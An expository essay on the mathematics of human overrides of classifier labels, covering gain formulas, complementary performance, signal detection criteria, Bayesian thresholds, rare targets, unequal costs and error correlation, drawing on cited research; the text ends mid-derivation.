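# When a human who can override a classifier makes it more accurate

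## What does it mean for a human override to add accuracy?

A classifier is a machine that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. Some classifiers sort skin lesions into cancerous and harmless, others sort videos into genuine and fake, and military ones sort objects in sensor images into targets and everything else. In many of these settings, a person sees the machine's label before anyone acts on it and may override it by choosing the other label. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, describe this arrangement as the dominant way of using predictive AI alongside human experts. Part of the case for it is legal and moral. A human expert can answer for a decision in a way that an algorithm cannot, and the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Those reasons would hold even if the person made the results slightly worse, so whether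 the person makes them more accurate is a separate question.

### Errors caught and labels spoiled

Suppose a classifier marks each object in a stream of aerial images as "target" or "not a target". An operator sees the image and the label, and either keeps the label or reverses it. Because there are only two classes, reversing a label corrects it if it was wrong and otherwise introduces an error.

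Three numbers then settle the result. Machine accuracy, *a*, is the share of objects that the machine labels correctly on its own. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of the machine's errors that the operator reverses. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the machine's correct labels that the operator reverses. Every object ends up in one of four cells, with these shares of the total:

| | Operator lets the label stand | Operator reverses the label |
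|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | *a*(1 − *f*), final label right | *af*, final label wrong |
| Machine is wrong | (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*), final label wrong | (1 − *a*)*h*, final label right |

Adding the two cells with a right final label gives the accuracy of machine and operator together, *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*. Subtracting the machine's own accuracy, *a*, leaves the gain from overriding:

gain = (1 − *a*)*h* − *af*

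The first term is the errors caught and the second is the correct labels spoiled, both as shares of all objects.

If a machine labels 1,000 objects with 90% accuracy, 900 labels are correct and 100 are wrong. Suppose the operator catches 60% of the errors (*h* = 0.60) and reverses 5% of the correct labels (*f* = 0.05). The operator then fixes 60 labels and spoils 45, a net gain of 15 that raises accuracy to 91.5%. The gain is only 1.5 percentage points, even though the operator catches most of the errors, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one and even a low rate of needless reversals spoils many of them.

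The gain is positive when (1 − *a*)*h* is larger than *af*. Dividing both sides by *f*(1 − *a*) turns this into a comparison of two ratios:

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The left side is how many times more likely the operator is to reverse a wrong label than a right one, which is 12 in the example. The right side is the odds that the machine is correct, which are 9 to 1. Because 12 is greater than 9, the operator adds accuracy. An operator who reversed labels by tossing a coin would have *h* equal to *f*, a ratio of one, and would lower the accuracy of any machine that is right more than half the time.

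Equivalently, the gain is positive exactly when more than half of all overrides are correct. Overrides make up (1 − *a*)*h* + *af* of the cases, and the first term is the share correctly overridden. In the example, 60 of the operator's 105 overrides are correct, or 57%. An organisation can check this condition from a log of overrides alone, without estimating *a*, *h* or *f*, provided that somebody eventually finds out what the objects were.

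The same inequality also fixes the machine accuracy at which the operator stops helping. Setting the gain to zero gives (1 − *a*)*h* = *af*, hence *h* = *a*(*h* + *f*), and the break-even accuracy is

*a* = *h*/(*h* + *f*)

For the operator above, the break-even machine accuracy is 0.60/0.65, or 92.3%. If the operator's two rates stay the same, the gain from overrides shrinks steadily as the machine's accuracy approaches that point, and beyond it the overrides lower accuracy. The two rates may change with the machine, since a better machine makes different errors.

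### Better than the person, the machine, or both

The gain formula compares the pair with the machine working alone, but many experiments have instead compared people with AI support to people without it. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, point out that various studies found the supported people did better, often without analysing whether the pair also outperformed the AI. A person who can override the AI may be more accurate than a person working alone and still be no more accurate than the AI alone.

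Complementary performance is the stricter standard, requiring the human and machine together to be more accurate than either alone. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Hemmer and colleagues illustrate it with 25 decisions, of which the AI gets 13 wrong and the human 15. A pair that makes 9 errors meets the standard. A pair that made 14 errors would be more accurate than the human but less accurate than the AI, so an organisation that cared only about accuracy would do better to use the AI alone.

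Real data can fall in that middle zone. Berger's team pooled ten datasets of judgements between two options, on topics including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and criminal rearrest. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of those. In another 13%, the person was right and the AI was wrong, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those.

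These figures give a rough estimate of *h* and *f* if we assume, as Berger and colleagues do in their model, that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI alone gets 770 right. People catch about 104 of its 230 errors, so *h* is about 0.45, and they spoil about 139 of its 770 correct answers, so *f* is about 0.18. The pair ends up at about 73.5%, which is better than the 69% or so that people would have scored alone but worse than the AI's 77%. The overrides lowered the AI's accuracy because only about 43% of them were correct. The break-even accuracy for these values of *h* and *f* is about 72%, which the AI alone already exceeded. These averages combine datasets that differ a good deal, and in some of them people with advice did beat the AI.

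A pair can also be more accurate than the machine but less accurate than the person alone. For example, if the machine is right 70% of the time and the person alone 85%, a pair that is right 80% of the time improves on the machine by 10 points but falls 5 points short of the person. A positive gain over the machine therefore guarantees complementary performance only when the machine is more accurate than the person, because a pair that beats the more accurate of the two also beats the other.

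### The Human Correction theorem

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi turn this reasoning into a theorem in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (October 2026). They call complementary performance "synergy" and record each case with three digits, which stand for the human's own judgement, the machine's judgement and the final decision, in that order. Each digit is 1 for right or 0 for wrong. In the pattern 101, the human was right, the machine was wrong and the final decision was right. In 010, the human was wrong, the machine was right and the human's error prevailed.

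The theorem assumes that the machine is more accurate than the human and that, when the two give the same answer, the final decision is that answer. The paper calls the second assumption Agreement. Under these assumptions, Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for synergy. Human Correction is the condition that, when the final decision matches the human's answer and not the machine's, the machine is more likely wrong than right. In the digits, this means pattern 101 is more frequent than pattern 010.

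This is the inequality from the aerial images in different notation. The operator catches an error when the machine is wrong and the final decision is right, which covers the patterns 101 and 001. Agreement rules out 001, where the human and the machine give the same wrong answer but the final decision differs, so caught errors have the frequency of 101, which is (1 − *a*)*h*. The operator spoils a label when the machine is right and the final decision is wrong. Agreement rules out 110, which leaves only 010, with frequency *af*. Human Correction therefore means that (1 − *a*)*h* > *af*, so the pair is more accurate than the machine. Since the machine is more accurate than the human by the first assumption, the pair is also more accurate than the human.

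People sometimes violate Agreement by reversing a label that matches their own first impression. Clinicians did so at least once in each of the seven clinical studies that the paper examines. Campagner and colleagues cover these cases with a more general theorem, which restores the patterns 001 and 110 to the comparison. The gain formula still holds, because *h* and *f* count every reversal of the machine's label, whatever the person thought beforehand.

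If the human is more accurate than the classifier, the condition is reversed. The requirement is then "Algorithmic Correction", which means that in the cases where the person defers to the machine, the person's own answer must have been wrong more often than right.

The theorem is little more than arithmetic, and it does not establish what would make a person's overrides mostly correct, but it shows that their correctness is the quantity to look at. Human Correction assumes that the person working alone is less accurate than the machine, but makes no other use of the person's solo accuracy. Return to the 1,000 objects and suppose the operator, labelling them all without help, would get 800 right: 60 of the 100 that the machine gets wrong, and 740 of the 900 that it gets right. Operator and machine then disagree on 220 objects. If the operator overrode the machine on all of them, this would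 correct 60 errors but introduce 160 new ones, reducing accuracy from 90% to 80%. The operator in the earlier example chooses to override the machine on only 105 of the 220, including all 60 where the machine is wrong, and so raises accuracy to 91.5% despite being less accurate than the machine when working alone.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) proved in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that complementary performance is impossible if one party, human or algorithm, has the lower loss (roughly, the lower error rate) on every type of input. Their model mixes the two parties by weights, so the combined loss on each type lies between the two separate losses. It leaves out the possibility that a person could spot a wrong label among correct ones of the same type. Campagner and colleagues object to such models on much the same ground, that an expert weighs the machine's output case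 by case. The objection seems right for an operator with a reverse button, but it shows only that an override can add accuracy, not that it will. If the operator cannot tell cases of the same type apart, the impossibility result describes the situation well.

### More than two classes

Overriding a wrong label is guaranteed to correct it only when there are exactly two labels. Suppose the machine has to choose among "tank", "truck" and "bus", and it labels a bus a tank. The operator sees that it is not a tank and changes the label to "truck". The override was justified because the machine was wrong, but accuracy is unchanged because the new label is also wrong.

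*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) calls an override that changes a wrong answer to a right one a rescue, and one that changes a right answer to a wrong one a regression. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of cases. Overrides that replace one wrong answer with another don't affect it. In the paper, AI systems override the majority answer among 16 attempts at a competition-mathematics question, but the same calculation applies when a human overrides a classifier.

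The rule that more than half of overrides must be correct is then too strict. If 100 overrides fix 40 errors, replace 30 correct labels with wrong ones, and swap 30 wrong labels for other wrong ones, accuracy rises even though only 40 of the overrides are correct. The gain formula still holds if *h* counts only the errors that the person changes to the correct label.

With three or more classes, the human and the machine can also disagree and both be wrong. Hemmer's team imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer, when the tumour is actually benign. Choosing either answer would be a mistake, but discussing the reasons behind them might lead to the correct one.

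Ma and Zhang's results also show that override rules with similar net gains in accuracy can differ in how often they spoil correct answers. One of their methods had the model write eight programs and overrode the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. Requiring five to agree produced 2.81 rescues (wrong answers corrected) and 0.67 regressions (correct answers spoiled) per 100 cases. Requiring six produced 2.59 rescues and no regressions. The net gains are close, at 2.15 and 2.59 points, but someone who minds a spoiled label more than a missed error would not consider the rules nearly equivalent. Plain accuracy doesn't reflect that preference because it counts both errors equally.

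### Sensitivity and criterion

In practice, *h* and *f* move together, because an operator who grows more suspicious of the classifier will catch more of its errors and also overturn more of its correct labels. Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate how well a person can see a difference from how readily they act on it.

In the theory, the judge forms an impression on each case of how strongly the evidence points towards one answer. The impression contains noise, meaning variation unrelated to the true answer, caused by things like haze, odd camera angles or a lapse of attention. Real targets therefore produce a spread of impressions, other objects produce another, and the two overlap. Sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two spreads, measured in standard deviations of the noise (the standard deviation is the usual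 measure of a spread's width). At a *d*′ of zero the judge can only guess, and at 3 or more the spreads hardly overlap. The criterion is the strength of evidence at which the judge switches from one answer to the other. Better images or more training can raise sensitivity, while the criterion is more like a policy that the judge can change immediately. The simplest version of the theory gives both spreads the same bell shape and width. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies this version to people working with a two-class machine.

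Researchers apply signal detection theory to overrides in two ways. The first treats the human and the machine as two detectors looking at the same objects. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) models an autonomous weapon this way. The human and the automation each have their own sensitivity and criterion for distinguishing legitimate targets from noise.

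The other way is to treat the machine's mistakes as the thing to detect. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for this reading of oversight, in which sensitivity is how well people can detect errors and the criterion governs their tendency to report one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI-assisted text. The "hit rate" there is the share of errors that the checker corrects, and the "false-alarm rate" is the share of true statements that the checker changes. These are *h* and *f* under older names. (Berger and colleagues count in the opposite direction, with a hit meaning that the person follows correct advice, so their rates need converting before anyone compares them with these.)

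A criterion can shift a lot while the catch rate barely changes, so reporting only the catch rate can miss the shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review recommendations that were either correct or contained a planted error, and varied how much detail each recommendation included about its own checking. On average, the models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But as the detail increased, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

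The operator with *h* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.05 has a sensitivity to the machine's errors of about 1.9, if the spreads have the simple bell shape. Keeping that sensitivity, and the 1,000 objects with a machine that is 90% accurate, and moving only the criterion gives the following:

| Operator's criterion | *f* | *h* | Errors caught | Correct labels spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0.10 | 0.73 | 73 | 90 | 88.3% |
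| As in the example | 0.05 | 0.60 | 60 | 45 | 91.5% |
| Strict | 0.02 | 0.44 | 44 | 18 | 92.6% |

All three rows describe the same person, with the same perceptual ability, viewing the same images. With the strict criterion, the operator misses more than half of the machine's errors, but the final labels are over four points more accurate than with the lax criterion.

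## How strong must the human's contrary evidence be?

A stricter criterion for overriding made the operator's final labels more accurate, but tightening it further eventually stops helping, because an operator who never overrides leaves accuracy at 90%. The best criterion is the one at which one more override is as likely to correct a wrong label as to change a right one. Bayes' theorem gives the strength of evidence required at that point.

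### The override rule

Before looking at the image, the operator knows only the label and the machine's record. If such labels are right 90% of the time, the odds that this one is right are 9 to 1. The image then adds evidence. The likelihood ratio against the label is how many times more probable this evidence is if the label is wrong than if it is right. Bayes' theorem, in the odds form that lecture slides from NYU apply to detection, combines the two:

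odds that the label is wrong, given the evidence = likelihood ratio against the label × odds that the label was wrong beforehand

Suppose the machine labels an object "target", and the operator sees an outline that is four times as probable for a non-target as for a target. The odds that the label is wrong rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. The operator should still leave the label alone despite this evidence, because the label becomes more likely wrong than right only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9.

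If the two possible mistakes differ in cost, the operator should compare expected costs instead of probabilities. Keeping the label risks a wrong acceptance, and reversing it risks a wrong override. Reversal has the lower expected cost when the probability that the label is wrong, times the cost of a wrong acceptance, exceeds the probability that it is right, times the cost of a wrong override. Rearranging gives the general rule:

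override when: likelihood ratio against the label > (odds that the label is right) × (cost of a wrong override ÷ cost of a wrong acceptance)

The right-hand side is the threshold that the strength of the human's evidence must exceed. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a threshold of the same form for correcting AI-written text, which is the odds that a statement is true times a ratio of stakes. Those stakes include lost value as well as harm, so a wrong correction counts as both the damage from the new error and the lost benefit of the true statement it replaced.

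Within each section of the stream, this rule resembles the earlier condition that *h*/*f* must exceed *a*/(1 − *a*), and the right-hand sides are identical when both kinds of error are equally serious. But this rule applies to each override separately rather than to the average of all overrides. The operator with *h* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.05 made many individual overrides on evidence weaker than 9 to 1. That operator still passed the average test, with a ratio of 12, because better overrides elsewhere made up for the weak ones.

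When the two classes are equally common, evidence of 9 to 1 would make a person who had not seen the machine's label 90% sure of the answer. So to overrule a machine that is right 90% of the time, the person must be more than 90% sure on their own evidence alone. They don't need to be that sure often.

### An overseer who is right 77% of the time

Suppose an overseer can tell targets from other objects with a sensitivity of *d*′ = 1.5. On a scale with zero halfway between the two classes, the overseer's impressions centre on +0.75 for targets and −0.75 for other objects, each with a standard deviation of one. Working alone when half the objects are targets, the overseer answers "target" whenever the impression is above zero, and is right 77.3% of the time.

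The machine is right 90% of the time on each class. Assume for now that, within each class, the noise in its evidence is independent of the noise in the overseer's. (Shared noise makes the overseer less useful.) The machine's label then doesn't change how well the overseer can tell the classes apart, so the overseer can tell the machine's errors from its correct labels equally well.

If the overseer could give only a verdict, with no indication of its strength, overriding the machine would never be worthwhile. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, show that when independent judges vote on two equally likely options, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. The overseer's odds are 3.4 to 1 and the machine's are 9 to 1, so the rule sides with the machine whenever they disagree.

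But the overseer has more than a verdict. Some impressions barely favour one class and others favour it heavily. For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio in favour of a target at an impression *x* is

e^(*d*′*x*) = e^(1.5*x*)

which is 1 at the midpoint and grows quickly on either side. An impression of −0.5 is only about 2 to 1 against a target, while an impression of −2 is about 20 to 1 against. Evidence of 9 to 1 against a "target" label therefore corresponds to an impression below −ln(9)/1.5, or −1.46. By symmetry, the overseer should reverse a "not a target" label only when the impression is above +1.46. Between those two points, the overseer should go along with whatever label the machine has given.

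In the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, the machine labels a case first, and the human then applies a criterion that depends on the label. The human needs less evidence to say "target" after a "target" label than after the opposite one. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, call this the most common account of how people use machines that give binary advice. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* derives the two criteria from the ordinary formula for an unaided judge by replacing the share of targets among all cases with the share among cases given each label.

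The areas under the curves give the overseer's catch rate and false override rate. Suppose the machine has labelled an object "target". If the object is a non-target, the overseer's impressions of such objects centre on −0.75 and 23.7% of them fall below −1.46, so the catch rate is *h* = 0.237. If it is a target, the impressions centre on +0.75 and only 1.3% of them fall that low, so the false override rate is *f* = 0.013. Out of 1,000 labels, the overseer corrects about 24 of the 100 errors and spoils about 12 of the 900 correct labels, which raises accuracy from 90% to 91.2%.

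*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the online supplement to the experimental paper *Leaving money on the table* (2025), reaches the same answer by following the two classes instead of the two kinds of label. On the 90% of targets that the machine labels correctly, the overseer uses the lenient criterion and keeps 98.7% of the labels. On the 10% that it misses, the overseer uses the demanding criterion and corrects 23.7% of the labels. The pair's hit rate is the weighted sum, 91.2%, and the same calculation for the other class gives a false-alarm rate of 8.8%. These rates correspond to a sensitivity of *d*′ = 2.70 for the pair, compared with 2.56 for the machine alone.

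An overseer who sets the bar in the wrong place can do considerably worse, and the direction of the mistake matters:

| Evidence the overseer demands | Errors caught, of 100 | Correct labels spoiled, of 900 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 to 1 | 77 | 204 | 77.3% |
| More than 3 to 1 | 51 | 62 | 88.8% |
| More than 9 to 1 | 24 | 12 | 91.2% |
| More than 30 to 1 | 6 | 1 | 90.5% |

The overseer in the top row always acts on their own opinion, so the machine's labels have no effect on the result. An overseer who demands evidence of 3 to 1 is fairly cautious by everyday standards but still leaves the labels less accurate than the machine did. In this example, overrides reduce accuracy overall whenever the bar is below about 4 to 1. Setting the bar too high misses some of the possible gain but never takes accuracy below 90%, because the remaining overrides all have strong enough evidence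 to justify them. An overseer who is unsure where to set the bar should therefore lean towards leaving labels alone, at least when the two mistakes are equally bad.

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) treats the general case by comparing how far a person shifts their criterion between the two labels with how far they should. The right shift depends only on how informative the machine's labels are, not on the person's sensitivity or on the costs. The costs affect where the criteria lie but not the factor between them. In the example, the overseer needs a likelihood ratio in favour of a target of 1/9 after a "target" label and 9 after the other label, a factor of 81. If the person shifts too little, the pair's performance moves towards that of the human alone, and if they shift too much, it moves towards that of the machine alone.

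The model's assumption that the overseer sees equally well after either label looks doubtful in practice. Meyer and Kuchar mention an earlier experiment whose data suggest otherwise. One possible reason is that people look more carefully after an alert. If so, the overseer would have a higher *d*′ when checking "target" labels than when checking the others, and the catch rates for the two kinds of error would differ even with perfectly placed criteria.

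### When the machine shows the strength of its evidence

The bar of 9 to 1 is an average over labels that vary widely in reliability. If the machine works as signal detection theory assumes, it gives each object a score, with a sensitivity of 2.56, and labels the object a "target" whenever the score is above a cutoff. The label is the same however far above the cutoff the score is, but the odds that it is right are only about 1.7 to 1 when the score is 0.2 standard deviations above the cutoff, and about 170 to 1 when it is 2 standard deviations above.

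The machine's errors cluster near the cutoff. About 15% of its labels rest on odds below 3 to 1, and these contain 56% of its errors. An overseer who could see which labels these were would override them on fairly modest evidence and hardly ever override the rest. An overseer who sees only the label has to apply the 9 to 1 bar to every case. That bar is too low for the secure labels and too high for the doubtful ones, so the overseer lets through errors despite having good evidence of them.

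Now let the machine display its evidence. The best way to combine two independent pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihood ratios, or equivalently to add the logarithms. The logarithm of each party's likelihood ratio is its sensitivity times its impression, so the overseer should form the sum

1.5 × (overseer's impression) + 2.56 × (machine's impression)

and choose "target" when it is positive. Each impression gets a weight equal to the sensitivity of whoever formed it. Bartlett and McCarley call this rule optimal weighting, and the sensitivity it produces takes only a few steps to find. The overseer's term in the sum has class centres that are *d*′_H² apart and a variance of *d*′_H², where *d*′_H is the human's sensitivity. The machine's term behaves likewise with its own sensitivity, *d*′_M. Adding independent terms adds the distances and adds the variances, so the centres of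 the sum are *d*′_H² + *d*′_M² apart, and its standard deviation is the square root of the same quantity. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

team *d*′ = √(*d*′_H² + *d*′_M²)

For the overseer and the machine this is √(1.5² + 2.56²) = 2.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of 93.1%. The gain over the machine alone is 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points from the bare label, even though neither the overseer nor the machine has become any better at telling the classes apart on its own. The overseer catches about 50 of the 100 errors instead of 24 and spoils about 19 correct labels instead of 12.

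*Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* (Sorkin, 2002) gives a more general version of the equation for a team of any size, including teams whose members share some of their noise. It reduces to the sum of squares when the members' evidence is independent. The members can be people, machines or sensors, since the equation uses only their sensitivities and correlations.

Bartlett and McCarley also describe several cruder ways of combining two judgements. Applied to the overseer and the machine, they give a sense of how much the choice of method matters:

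| How the pair reaches its answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin whenever human and machine disagree | 83.7% |
| Use the machine's label on a random 90% of cases and the human's own verdict on the rest | 88.7% |
| Always accept the machine's label | 90.0% |
| See the label only, and override at 9 to 1 | 91.2% |
| See the machine's evidence, and weight it equally with one's own | 92.5% |
| See the machine's evidence, and weight each by its sensitivity | 93.1% |

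An overseer who follows the machine on 90% of cases because it is right 90% of the time, a rule known as probability matching, loses accuracy by taking back control at random, without regard to the evidence. More surprisingly, an overseer who sees how strong the machine's evidence is and weights it equally with their own impression does better than one who sees only the machine's label and uses it perfectly. Equal weighting gives the overseer's impression too much weight, but the extra information more than makes up for it. That suggests designers should show the strength of the machine's evidence whenever they can, although the ranking assumes that people use this information.

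Many machines do give only a label, and for these the sum of squares overstates what a pair can achieve. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible result for a range of sensitivities, adjusting the machine's cutoff and the human's two criteria together. When human and machine each have a sensitivity of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3 with a bare label, whereas the sum of squares promises 1.41. They then fitted a simple correction to the formula:

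team *d*′ ≈ √(*d*′_H² + *d*′_M² − 0.3 *d*′_H *d*′_M)

The subtracted term represents the information lost by reducing the machine's evidence to two values. It is fitted rather than derived. With the best-fitting coefficient, 0.3024, the formula accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the calculated values.

For the overseer and the machine, the approximation gives a sensitivity of 2.77 and an accuracy of 91.7%, slightly above the exact values of 2.70 and 91.2%. It seems to overestimate slightly when the machine is much better than the human. For a machine with a sensitivity of 2 and a human with a sensitivity of 1, it gives 2.10, while Meyer and Kuchar calculated about 2.06. That difference is small, but the human adds only 0.06 in this case, so the approximation overstates the human's contribution by more than half. It is good enough for a first estimate of a pair's performance, but less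 suitable for deciding whether a weaker human adds anything.

All of these calculations assume that the overseer knows both sensitivities and can turn an impression into a likelihood ratio. Real overseers would have to learn from experience how strong contrary evidence must be to justify an override. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how hard that is, without assuming bell curves or independent evidence. Its decision maker has their own level of confidence, sees the machine's confidence, makes a binary decision and then finds out the true answer.

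In general, the decision maker has to learn separately what to do for every combination of the two confidence levels. With 10 levels of human confidence and 100 levels of machine confidence, there are 1,000 combinations, and it takes many cases to see each one often enough. Learning is much easier under perfect alignment, which means that the chance that the answer is "yes" never falls when both the human's confidence and the machine's confidence in "yes" rise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the best policy is then a single cutoff on the machine's confidence for each level of the human's. The example then has only 10 cutoffs to learn, no matter how many levels of machine confidence there are. As in the override rule, how bad each of the two mistakes is determines how probable "yes" must be before it becomes the better choice.

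The overseer and machine described above meet this condition, since more evidence for a target from either one always makes a target more likely. The theorem also depends on the decision maker learning the true answer after each case, so an overseer who never finds out what an object was cannot discover the right cutoff this way.

### Rare targets

The 9 to 1 figure applied to both labels because the classes were equally common and the machine was equally accurate on each. In most searches, targets are rare, so one label is much more likely to be correct than the other.

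Suppose 2% of objects are targets, and the machine has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its accuracy is 95%, which on its own would suggest a bar of 19 to 1. Among 10,000 objects there are 200 targets and 9,800 others. The machine's labels divide as follows:

| Machine's label | Right | Wrong | Odds that the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Target" | 190 | 490 | 0.39 to 1 |
| "Not a target" | 9,310 | 10 | 931 to 1 |

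A "target" label is right only 28% of the time, even though the machine catches 95% of targets, because it mislabels a few of every hundred other objects and there are very many of them. A "not a target" label is almost certainly right, so the odds of being right are not 19 to 1 for either label.

Before the machine labels an object, the odds are 49 to 1 against its being a target. A "target" label is 19 times as likely for a target as for another object, so it lowers the odds against to 49 to 19, or about 2.6 to 1. The opposite label multiplies the original odds against by 19, giving 931 to 1. If targets were rarer, both figures would rise, but the second would still be 361 times the first.

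If both kinds of error are equally bad, the overseer needs no contrary evidence to reverse a "target" label, and should keep it only if their own impression favours a target by more than 2.6 to 1. To reverse a "not a target" label, the overseer would need an impression that favours a target by more than 931 to 1. Someone with a sensitivity of 1.5 forms so strong an impression of only about 7 in every 100,000 targets, so in practice the 10 missed targets will stay missed.

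Following these two bars, the overseer reverses 449 of the 490 false "target" labels and 86 of the 190 true ones. Accuracy rises from 95% to 98.6%, a much larger gain than in the balanced stream. But labelling every object "not a target" would score 98%, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. The reversals also reduce the number of correctly labelled targets from 190 to 104.

Changing the machine's cutoff could achieve much of what the overseer achieves here. The machine's 5% error rate on each class reflects a cutoff suited to a balanced stream. If its designers moved the cutoff to suit a stream with 2% targets, the same machine would correctly label 136 of the 200 targets and raise only 23 false alarms, for an accuracy of 99.1% without an overseer. It would make fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the original machine and overseer together. An override that seems valuable may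 therefore be compensating for a badly placed cutoff.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a human monitoring an automated alarm and found that the pair's performance is highly sensitive to how the alarm's cutoff interacts with the human's strategy. Designers usually chose the cutoff that gave the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. In the model, that cutoff did not give the best performance for the pair, and designers could gain a lot by considering the human's workload when setting it.

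### Unequal costs

The bar also differs between labels when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The overseer can treat a harmless object as a target either by wrongly accepting a "target" label or by wrongly overriding a "not a target" label. If that mistake becomes ten times as serious, the bar for reversing a "target" label falls by a factor of ten, and the bar for reversing a "not a target" label rises by the same factor.

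In the earlier example, the stream is balanced and the machine is right 90% of the time. If a false target is ten times as bad as a missed one, the contrary evidence needed to reverse a label is 0.9 to 1 for "target" labels and 90 to 1 for the others. The overseer should therefore reverse a "target" label unless their own impression at least slightly favours a target. If only accuracy mattered, reversing that label would take contrary evidence stronger than 9 to 1.

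Out of 1,000 objects, the machine alone produces 50 false targets and 50 missed ones. If a missed target counts as 1 and a false target as 10, these errors have a weighted total of 550. The overseer removes about 40 of the 50 false targets but also reverses about 112 correct "target" labels. The weighted total falls to about 265, while accuracy falls from 90% to 83%. Judged by accuracy alone, the overseer seems to make things worse, but an organisation that set the bar for overriding at 9 to 1 to protect its accuracy figures would be accepting far more false targets, the mistake it most wants to avoid.

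## How much does it matter that human and machine err on different cases?

The 3.1-point gain from combining the overseer's evidence with the machine's depended on assuming that the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other. This is rarely true when both judge the same image. Haze that makes a truck look like a tank to the machine may do the same to the overseer, who will then approve the wrong label with some confidence.

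### The cases an overseer could correct

An overseer can improve on the machine only in cases that the machine gets wrong and the overseer, judging alone, would get right. The opportunity is the share of such cases. It depends on the machine's accuracy *a*, the overseer's own accuracy *b*, and the error correlation φ, which is the correlation across cases between the overseer being wrong and the machine being wrong.

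If the two kinds of error were unrelated, both parties would be wrong in (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of cases. A correlation adds φ times the standard deviations of the two errors, and an event with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Therefore

both wrong = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + φ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

The machine is wrong in 1 − *a* of cases altogether. Taking away those where the human is wrong too leaves

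opportunity = (1 − *a*)*b* − φ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

For the 90% machine and the 77.3% overseer, the square root is about 0.126. The opportunity is 7.7% of cases at φ = 0 and 4.0% at φ = 0.3. The share of cases where the machine is right and the overseer is wrong is *a*(1 − *b*) minus the same φ term.

| φ | Overseer right, machine wrong | Overseer wrong, machine right | Share of disagreements in which the overseer is right |
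|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 20.4% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 5.8% | 18.5% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 4.0% | 16.6% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0.2% | 12.9% | 2% |

As the correlation between their errors (φ) rises, the cases where only the overseer is right and the cases where only the machine is right fall by the same number. The first group is smaller, so it shrinks by a larger proportion. The overseer therefore disagrees with the machine less often and is right in a smaller share of the disagreements. At about φ = 0.62, the overseer makes every error the machine makes, so no override can correct the machine. φ can't go any higher for this pair because the machine makes fewer errors than the overseer.

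### Why different errors are not enough

It is tempting to conclude that an overseer with a low φ will improve the machine's results. Suppose, though, that the overseer's verdict always replaces the machine's. The cases where both are right stay right, and the cases where both are wrong stay wrong. The change in accuracy is the first kind of disagreement minus the second:

[(1 − *a*)*b* − φ√(…)] − [*a*(1 − *b*) − φ√(…)] = *b* − *a*

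The φ terms cancel, so the two kinds of disagreement differ by 12.7 points in every row of the table, apart from rounding. Always siding with the overseer therefore lowers accuracy by 12.7 points, and settling each disagreement by coin toss lowers it by half as much, whatever the correlation.

When human and machine errors have a low correlation, the overseer can correct more of the machine's errors, but only by overriding selectively. If the overseer never reverses a label they agree with, the gain can't exceed the share of cases where the machine is wrong and they are right. An overseer who knew which disagreements they were right about would reach that limit, adding 7.7 points at φ = 0. The overseer with *d*′ = 1.5, whose evidence is often weak, adds 1.2 points when the machine gives only a label and 3.1 when it also shows its evidence.

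### When the evidence itself is correlated

The error correlation describes verdicts, but we need the correlation between the impressions behind them to find out how much of the opportunity an overseer can use. Let *r* be the correlation, among objects of the same class, between the noise in the overseer's impression and the noise in the machine's.

Anyone who knows the machine's impression can predict part of the overseer's. Take the overseer's impression and subtract *r* times the machine's. The noise that remains is uncorrelated with the machine's noise and has a variance of 1 − *r*². The centres of the two classes, which were *d*′_H apart, are now *d*′_H − *r*·*d*′_M apart. What is left is a separate piece of evidence with a sensitivity of (*d*′_H − *r*·*d*′_M)/√(1 − *r*²). Independent pieces of evidence combine by adding their squared sensitivities, so

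team *d*′² = *d*′_M² + (*d*′_H − *r*·*d*′_M)²/(1 − *r*²)

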